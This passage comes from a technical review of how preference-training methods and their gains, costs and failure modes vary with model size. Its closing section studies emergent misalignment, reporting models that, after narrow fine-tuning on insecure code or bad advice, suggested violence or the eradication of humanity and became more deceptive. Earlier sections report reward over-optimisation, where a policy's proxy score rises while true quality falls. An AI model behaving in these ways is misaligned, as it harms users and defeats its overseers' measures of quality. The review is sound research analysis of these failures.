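The standard deviations are also in some doubt. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds, which suggests that the shuffling bug affected these runs too. Identical models should give identical answers when they always choose the most probable token, as they did in this test, yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20 methods. The paper doesn't explain this variation, and every significance test in the comparison depends on it.

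### Rankings after tuning each method

A much larger computing budget allows a fairer comparison. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, spent about 651 GPU-days, more than 60 times as much as Li. They started from base models, gave each one the same SFT, and then trained it with eight preference methods. For each method they tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and compared the best results. (SimPO got only one learning rate on Llama 3.1 8B.)

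SimPO's best β was 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, 2.0 for general chat with Mistral 7B and 20 for maths with Qwen 2.5. The maths value was the largest tested, so the true optimum may be higher. Any study that uses one β for all its models will favour some of them by accident.

Unequal tuning can also make one method appear better than another. *SimPO* tested 12 combinations of β and γ for its own method but only three values of β for DPO, the smallest being 0.01. On Llama-3-8B, SimPO beat DPO by 22.0% to 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same training datasets on the similar Llama 3.1 8B and found that DPO did best with a β of 0.003, well below the smallest value tested in *SimPO*. SimPO's lead in their study was only 0.8 points, about one standard error.

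What remained after tuning was a difference between two groups of methods. Let r be the score that a method assigns to an answer, such as DPO's log-ratio. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, r_w − r_l. A pointwise loss has separate terms for each answer, one that pushes r_w up and another that pushes r_l down. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for answer length:

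| Method | Type of loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 |

At 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this division produces the largest advantage. If the type of loss made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 70 times, so p = 0.014, the lowest value this test can give. The result was the same on three other measures of chat quality, but these are hardly independent, since they all score the same eight trained models. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the result, because every pairwise method still scored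 higher than every pointwise one when the researchers averaged each method's three best configurations.

At 3B, the pairwise group leads by 0.5 points on this test (p = 0.057), leads on two other measures with the minimum p-value, and is level on the fourth. The difference between the groups is smaller than at 8B, but it doesn't reverse. The lower scores at 3B don't explain the smaller difference, because it is also smaller in relative terms. The pairwise average is 5% higher than the pointwise average at 3B and 23% higher at 8B.

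The order within the pairwise group changes. DPO leads at 3B and ORPO at 8B. On Mistral 7B, IPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO leads on ArenaHard, a set of harder technical questions. But the differences are often smaller than their margins of error, so one would expect the leader to change if the methods were about equally good. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on Mistral too.

### Why the gap might depend on size

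Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of loss asks the model to learn. Suppose that for some prompt the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The model already ranks them correctly. Now subtract 2 from both scores:

| Scores (preferred, rejected) | Pairwise loss: −log σ(r_w − r_l) | Pointwise loss: −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l) |
|---|---|---|
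| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The ranking is no better, and the pairwise loss is unchanged. The pointwise loss has more than halved, so training with it will push the model toward this shift. The paper proves in general that adding the same small amount to every score for a prompt does not change a pairwise loss, because the contributions of the preferred and rejected answers cancel, and that in a pointwise loss they cancel only by coincidence.

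The difference between pointwise and pairwise losses matters if the scores for some prompts are all high or all low, which the paper calls prompt bias. A pointwise loss rewards the model for removing this bias as well as for ranking the answers, and both use some of its limited capacity. If the task is very hard for the model, it has too little capacity to remove much bias, and both kinds of loss do about equally badly. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity to remove the bias and rank the answers, and both losses do well. On tasks between these extremes, pairwise methods do better because they use capacity to rank difficult pairs that pointwise methods use to remove bias.

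The researchers tested whether the ranking holds across sizes using tiny networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units, which had to rank pairs of numbers. When the data had no prompt bias, all the losses did equally well at every size. With bias, the losses' results overlapped at one unit, the pairwise losses did clearly better at three, and the gap closed above four. Results also differed by size in the full-sized models, where the pairwise methods left more prompt bias in place at 8B, but the results at 3B were mixed.

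The account fits the chat results if general chat is hard for a 3B model and of intermediate difficulty for an 8B one. It also fits the summarisation task, which was easy enough for seven of the eight methods to win more than 90% of comparisons on the 3B model. But nobody measured difficulty separately from the results it is supposed to explain. The proof covers the direction in which each loss pushes the model, but not how much capacity this uses, and findings from a network with eight hidden units may not carry over to a model with eight billion parameters.

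The account predicts that the gap on chat data should close again for a sufficiently large model. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters and was compared on maths, where the gap was still growing. At 7B the two groups' average scores over six maths tests overlapped, while at 14B every pairwise method averaged higher than every pointwise one. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests, the groups weren't separated even at 14B, and Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, scored highest. On the harder MATH500, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one at both sizes. These results are consistent with the gap depending on difficulty, but 14B is too small to show whether it eventually closes.

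### The ranking also changes when the size does not

A ranking can change between tasks on a single model. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma in more than 3,500 runs. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma compared the trained models' outputs with those of the SFT model they started from.

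| Win rate against the SFT model | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

IPO ties for second place on summarisation, but twelve other methods beat it on chat. With 200 prompts per comparison, a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an 18-point drop is unlikely to be noise. If a study had compared two model sizes using a different task for each, this change in ranking would have looked like a reversal caused by scale.

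Smaller differences in these results mean little. The judge was right only about 70% of the time. If it was equally likely to err whichever response was better, even a method that always beat the SFT model would have an expected win rate of 70%, so the best methods' win rates are close together near that limit. An equal budget also doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tested, and some might have improved with a lower one.

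### Which reversals hold up

The claim that SimPO becomes the best method at 7B has the least support. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen 2.5 on maths, and after tuning, SimPO came last of their eight methods on GSM8K, with 78.9% against DPO's 83.0%. At 14B it came seventh. They started from the base version and used different training data, so this isn't an exact replication. But *SimPO* also reports that training with the method on general chat data lowered GSM8K scores relative to the SFT model in all four setups, although the method won on AlpacaEval 2.

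SFT's fall from first to last is more credible, because it appears under both kinds of matching and is larger than the likely noise. It may occur because a weak model can learn a lot from the reference solutions, while one that already solves three quarters of the problems can learn little from them. But the result comes from one model family on one task, with a single effective run per method at 7B. It also compares SFT with preference training, rather than preference losses with each other.

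None of these studies shows two well-tuned preference methods clearly swapping rank as the model grows. The best-supported difference, between pairwise and pointwise losses, has the same direction at 3B and 8B and changes only in size. KTO, which also scores answers one at a time, fits this pattern in Li's runs, where it was about level with DPO at 1.5B and 3.6 points behind at 7B. But this isn't evidence that rankings are stable, because most of the comparisons are too noisy to detect a reversal of two or three points, and none goes beyond 14 billion parameters.

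An affordable direct test on GSM8K would compare DPO and SimPO at 1.5B and 7B, using LoRA at both sizes. It would try 12 settings for each method at each size, then run the best setting with 17 working seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of two points, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at either size. At the running times and prices in Li's study, the experiment would take about 370 GPU-hours and cost around $1,100.

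## How model size changes the gains and costs of preference training

Preference training may do much more for one size of model than for another, even where the ranking of methods stays the same. Three quantities can change with size, though not necessarily together. The gain is the improvement in the behaviour that the training targets. The cost is the loss of other abilities, called the alignment tax. Over-optimisation is a fall in the true quality of the answers while the reward model's score keeps rising.

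If the effects of preference training vary with model size, there are at least four possible explanations. A larger model has more capacity, so it can learn finer distinctions. It also tends to start from a higher score, which leaves less room to improve. The reward model may score one size's answers more accurately than another's, and the training settings may suit one size better. The experimenter could change the reward model and the settings without changing the size of the model being trained.

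### From alignment tax to alignment bonus

An early worry was that aligning a model would make it less capable. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested for this loss in seven models of one design, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Rather than using preference training, they put a 4,600-word prompt before each input, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The effect of size depended on the test. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it lowered scores slightly at every size. The researchers suspected that the long prompt confused the small models, so capacity is a plausible explanation for the programming results.

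A few months later, InstructGPT beat a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size, which showed that the gain from preference training can outweigh a difference that large. The comparison didn't show how the gain changes with size, because the small model was tuned and the large one wasn't.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the full procedure at all seven sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two answers at a time. The researchers trained reward models on these choices, then used the reward models to train the language models with PPO. They averaged each model's accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the training lowered the small models' averages and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. With worked examples,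 the two large models did about as well as before the training. The researchers called the improvement an alignment bonus and added in a footnote that work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

By contrast, the gain, measured by converting crowdworkers' preferences to Elo ratings like those used in chess, was roughly similar across model sizes. Even models less than a fiftieth the size of the largest improved. A researcher would have concluded from the ratings alone that size hardly matters, or from the benchmarks alone that it decides whether to align a model at all.

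The benchmark trend may not be due to capacity alone. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward model had seen few answers like those of a small model. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the small models' losses, and they also found small models harder to train stably. The multiple-choice tests listed the options in the prompt, which helped large models and hurt small ones, so the change with size looks more sudden than it would in another format.

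Later results show that the tax isn't fixed by size. Li's 1.5B models kept their general reasoning scores almost unchanged, although their training was short and narrow. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained the 9-billion-parameter GLM4-9B in eight ways that differed in algorithm, reward model and number of answers sampled per prompt. The model scored 71.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before reinforcement learning, and these were its scores afterwards:

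| Reward model and answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 9B, 4 answers | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| 9B, 16 answers | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| 32B, 4 answers | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| 32B, 16 answers | 69.4 | 71.4 |

The same model's score fell by 2.0 points (an alignment tax) or rose by 0.8, depending on the procedure. PPO lowered the score in all four cases, and lowered it most with the larger reward model and more samples. Any claim that models above 13B have no alignment tax therefore needs to specify the procedure.

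### Laws of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because someone has to judge fresh answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

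They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

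The coefficient α determines how fast the score rises early on, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, whose peak score is β·d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. In an example with invented coefficients, α is 0.6 for both proxies, and β is 0.25 for the smaller and 0.20 for the larger.

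| d | KL divergence | Gold score, smaller proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 144 | −0.25 | 1.24 |

The score peaks at 1.01 with the smaller proxy, at a KL divergence of about 16, and at 1.48 with the larger one, at a divergence of about 55. A 20% lower β thus raises the best achievable score by 46% and lets the model move much further before its score starts to fall. At d = 12, the model trained on the smaller proxy is worse than it was before training.

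Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, the model being trained with reinforcement learning. They compared 1.2B and 6B policies against the same proxy reward models, one with 12 million parameters and one with 3 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was almost the same for both. In this experiment, the larger policy therefore didn't exploit the reward model's errors any more than the smaller one did. The researchers note that two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

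Bai and colleagues had found something similar with real preference data. They split the data in half, trained reward models on each half, optimised policies against one half's models and scored them with the other's. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, and larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation. When the researchers shrank the reward model along with the policy, the small policies scored poorly on the 52B reward model. If a study always matches the reward model's size to the policy's, a benefit of the better reward model will look like a benefit of the larger policy.

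The amount of preference data matters too. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a law in which the achievable gain from M comparisons, at a KL divergence of K, is roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. They tested the dependence on M with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well at all three sizes, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

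The K half of the law has a short proof that bears on policy size. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An inequality from information theory then limits the average gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

At K = 8, the gain can be at most 4 when σ = 1 and at most 2 when σ = 0.5. This training selects among answers the model could already give, so it can achieve less when those answers are all about equally good. If a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, it will gain less from the same KL divergence. That would explain the result for the 6B policy without any difference in how well it learns. This remains a conjecture, because Aouad and colleagues took all their answers from one 4B model and trained no policies.

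### Size has a larger effect with direct methods

DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained open Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9B models performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

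The size of the trained model did matter here. The 1B model began to over-optimise almost immediately and had much lower win rates than the other two models. The 6.9B model was more robust to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none.

This is compatible with the finding that policy size makes no difference. In DPO, the scaled log-ratio β·log(π/π_ref) acts as the reward model, so the policy and the reward model are the same network. Making the policy smaller therefore also makes the reward model smaller, and Gao and colleagues found that small reward models fail earlier than large ones.

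The experiment also provides evidence that capacity is the cause. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the log-ratios answer length alone could explain. Length explained much more at 1B than at 2.8B or 6.9B. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity relies on simple features of the preference data, such as people's frequent preference for longer answers, and exaggerates them. Length also explained more under tight KL constraints at every size, so the effect may depend on how much the model can change, with parameter count as only one of the limits.

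Tuning is another possible explanation. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones did, so differences at equal β may reflect how far each model moved. The researchers partly addressed this by plotting win rate against KL divergence, but a study that ran DPO once per size with β = 0.1 would leave it unaddressed.

### Whether larger models gain less

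Hou and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the gain from preference training shrinks as the policy model grows. They trained GLM policies of 9B, 32B and about 200B with the same reward model and training strategy. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three tests of maths, science and programming fell from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 points at 200B.

The 200B model probably gained less than the 9B model partly, but not entirely, because it had less room to improve. The 9B model averaged 32.3% on these tests before reinforcement learning and gained about 4.4 points, or 6.5% of the 67.7 points available. The 200B model gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share only if it had started at about 71%. That would have been an exceptionally high average for a 2024 model on tests this hard.

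Hou and colleagues suspect that the reward model is why larger policies gain less. Their training curves fit this explanation, since the reward kept rising long after the test scores had levelled off. A 32B reward model may also score a 200B model's reasoning inaccurately. Yet the gain still shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same labels can inherit the same errors, though, so its size is an imperfect measure of its quality. Using the same training strategy for every policy size could also have favoured the 9B model, since most of the team's experiments used that size.

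One way to remove the reward model's errors is to train on problems with checkable answers. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this with GRPO on maths problems, using seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5B to 72B and running each configuration three times. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This isn't preference training, but it uses the same kind of reinforcement learning. With L as the share of test problems that the model gets wrong and X as the amount of data or compute, the results followed

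log L = −k · log X + E

where the learning efficiency k and the constant E depend on the model's size. Larger models had a higher k:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters. A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, and a model nine times as large has 90%. Beyond 32B, k improved little. Formulas of the same shape fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B.

So larger models seem to benefit less in one study and more in the other. Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures the benefit. Hou and colleagues count points, while k describes the proportion by which failures shrink, which is a measure of headroom closed. Here is an invented pair of models that each get ten times more training:

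| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before | 90% | 45% |
| Learning efficiency k | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of failures removed | 11% | 21% |
| Points gained | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The larger model learns twice as efficiently by the formula and still gains fewer points.

This doesn't fully reconcile the results, because the share of headroom closed probably fell in Hou and colleagues' experiment too. Errors in a learned reward could explain the remaining difference if they hold larger policies back, but the studies also used different models and lengths of training. Training the same set of models with both kinds of reward, and reporting both points gained and the share of headroom closed, would show how much of the decline is due to the reward model.

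The length of training can change the answer too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes performance as an S-shaped function of compute, with separate parameters for the final ceiling and for how quickly a run approaches it. A run can lead early and still have the lower ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, gives the curve as

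r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where r₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C the compute spent, C_mid the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness. Suppose two models start at 30% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 100, the other a ceiling of 75% and a C_mid of 400. After 100 units of compute they score 45% and 39%. After 1,600 units they score 58% and 66%. If the models differed in size, a short study and a long one would disagree about which size benefits more.

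Size had a large effect in that work. According to the survey, a mixture-of-experts model labelled 17B×16 used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8B dense model. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Tan and colleagues also found that their maths training made the larger models worse at logic puzzles, though it barely changed scores on programming and science questions. In Bai and colleagues' earlier experiment, the small models lost other abilities instead. Capacity alone can't explain both results, since the larger models have more of it in each case. A model that learns more efficiently may specialise more when trained on a narrow set of problems than on general conversation, but neither experiment tested this.

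### Trustworthiness from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters

Preference training is supposed to make models more trustworthy as well as more pleasant, but most groups can only test this on small models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-7B and Pythia models with 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 100,000 examples from Bai and colleagues' conversation data. Each model received SFT, then either PPO or DPO. The changes below are relative to the model before SFT, averaged over the four models and both methods.

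| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral actions | 31% better |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more often |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 25% lower |
| Revealing private information from the conversation | 12% more often |
| Toxic text | No clear change |

For every measure except toxicity, the researchers report that the effect goes in the same direction across the models. This is decent evidence that the direction transfers between these sizes and to a second family. It is harder to judge whether the size of the effect changes with scale, because the learning rate changed too. It was 50 times lower at 6.9B than at 1.4B for SFT and DPO, and 200 times lower for PPO. Larger models often need lower rates, but these are very big reductions for a model five times as large. If the 6.9B model had changed less, nobody could tell whether its size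 or its learning rate was responsible.

Li and colleagues expect the harmful trends to continue above 7B parameters, because earlier work found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. But that finding doesn't show how training changes trustworthiness at different sizes. Even if a large and a small model were equally truthful beforehand, the same training could help one and harm the other.

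Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the TruthfulQA scores of their large models, and that the effect grew with size. Li and colleagues found a loss in truthfulness in the smaller Pythia models. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect changes sign somewhere between 7B and 52B parameters. But Li and colleagues trace most of the loss to the SFT stage, which taught the models to imitate the preferred answers. Bai and colleagues had no such stage; they began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had a helpful-assistant prompt in front of it, and did the rest with reinforcement learning. The change of sign could therefore come from the procedure rather than model size. Running Bai and colleagues' procedure on the Pythia models would help to settle this.

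### Whether larger models revert more easily

A gain is worth less if a little further training removes it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, and that larger models do so more strongly. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster. Among Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters, the larger ones lost their good behaviour faster at first and more slowly later.

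Ji and colleagues attribute this to differences in dataset size. They treat a language model as a compressor of all the text it has learned from. Under their assumptions, a small amount of new training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Alignment data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so the new training disturbs the fit to alignment data most. In support of this, versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama pretrained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens reverted faster the more pretraining they had.

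That derivation relates forgetting to the size of the datasets but not to the number of parameters, and Ji and colleagues leave the quantitative relation between model size and reversion to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists the model-size result among the experimental findings that support the theory, and extends the theory to individual training examples.

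Faster learning would explain the Qwen results equally well, without a pull towards the pretrained state. Tan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same number of examples, and this may also be true of bad examples. A larger model may also have reached a higher score before the reversal, so that its score had further to fall, which would not require such a pull either.

A related experiment by Ji and colleagues does not clearly show an effect of model size. They saved a model at three points during SFT, then compared the training loss when they trained it back towards an earlier point with the loss when they trained it forward. The loss was lower going back in every case, but the gap was smaller for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in five of the nine comparisons and larger in the other four.

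An experiment could test whether larger models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour or just learn faster. It would first train models of each size to the same safety score. It would then fine-tune one copy of each model on unsafe answers and another on an equally unfamiliar behaviour that pretraining doesn't favour, such as answering in an invented format. If the larger models learn both behaviours faster, the cause is faster learning in general. If they are faster only at becoming unsafe, they are reverting to their pretrained behaviour.

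## Emergent misalignment: why studies disagree about model size

Emergent misalignment is the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task. Many groups have studied it in different models, so it is a good test of how much a finding depends on the model. One study reports that larger models are much more susceptible, another finds no relation between size and susceptibility, and a third finds a weak trend in the opposite direction.

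### The original result

Betley, Warncke and colleagues released the finding in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. A copy trained on secure code did not. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

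Small models can also show emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips as training data instead of code. This result doesn't show how the strength of the effect changes with model size.

### A correlation that rests on the largest models

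In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, usually with two seeds. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The result is the gap between the secure copy's average score and the insecure copy's, which removes any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself.

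| Model | Total parameters | Starting checkpoint | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | Post-trained | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | Post-trained | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | Base | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | Post-trained | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
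| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | Post-trained | 0.22 | 0.18 |

An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The five models left out of the table had no significant gap.

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent if the copy trained on insecure code is significantly worse on both seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B meet that standard, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the gap correlates with parameter count at r = 0.67 (p = 0.012). When the researchers replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90.

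The count of two in 12 depends heavily on the significance threshold. On the first seed, Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same gap as Qwen3-235B, but its p-value was 0.051. Averaged over both seeds, Llama-3.1-70B (1.53) and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (1.82) had larger gaps than Qwen3-235B (1.12), but they failed the test because their scores were noisier. The three models whose insecure copy was significantly worse on only one seed are also all base models, so the count mixes model size with the type of starting checkpoint.

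The paper acknowledges that the correlation depends on the largest models. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the published gaps correlate with size at only about r = 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine data points. Among the larger models, GPT-4o's size is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published it, so the analysis uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. The paper also reports GPT-4o's gap inconsistently, as 13.4 points out of 100 in one place and 2.38 out of 10 in another.

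The three largest open models are mixtures of experts, and the analysis counts their total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. Both are well below the 70 billion of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a dense model that showed no consistent effect. If susceptibility depends on active parameters, there is no threshold at 200 billion.

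Learning rates are another possible cause of the trend. Schreiber and Goldstein used a scaling heuristic to set a separate rate for each model, so the rate could change along with model size. In their GPT-4o experiment, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

### No relation to size in EMERGE

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead used one learning rate for every model. Their benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight dense, post-trained models from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets chosen to cause emergent misalignment, then tested it for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and toxic content. The full test has 3,202 items, but they left out any item on the same subject as the training data, so a model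 trained on bad science advice, for example, wasn't scored on its answers about science.

Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The control for insecure code used secure code with mostly different prompts. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad answers and −0.023 in the controls, so the content of the answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning in general.

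For each behaviour, the shift is the rise in the misaligned rate divided by the headroom, which here means the room left to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every scored answer is now misaligned. The division matters most for deception, where the models started with rates between 40% and 70%. The deception rate rose by 35 percentage points in Gemma-3-12B and 27 in Ministral-3-14B, but Ministral had less room to rise, so its shift is larger (0.64 against 0.59). The overall ranking of the models is the same under a simple average of the raw rises across the eight behaviours.

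| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

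Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and shift. The rank correlation is −0.12, and exactly zero without Qwen3.8-27B, whose hybrid architecture may have limited what LoRA could change.

Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. The benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling the test items, so they leave out the variation between training seeds. Ministral's lead is probably too large to be due to chance, but the four models between 0.197 and 0.236 could easily rank in a different order in a second set of runs.

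The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. EMERGE stops at 70 billion parameters, and below that size Schreiber and Goldstein also found no consistent effect from insecure code. When Domingues and colleagues, in EMERGE, asked the models trained on insecure code Betley and colleagues' eight original questions, the average rate of misaligned answers across all eight models was 0.00. The studies disagree about data that does cause misalignment in small models. For such data, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.90 over a range that reaches 671 billion parameters, while EMERGE reports no trend over a much shorter range.

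### Comparing sizes within a family

Comparing two sizes from the same family removes many of the other differences between models, but the results still conflict. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report the results of that study as about 42% misaligned answers for the 32B model and 0 to 9% for the 8B model. In EMERGE, which includes the same two sizes, the 8B model shifted slightly more than the 32B model. *Thought Crime* studied reasoning models, whereas EMERGE turned reasoning off and averaged over 13 datasets. Either difference could have changed the order.

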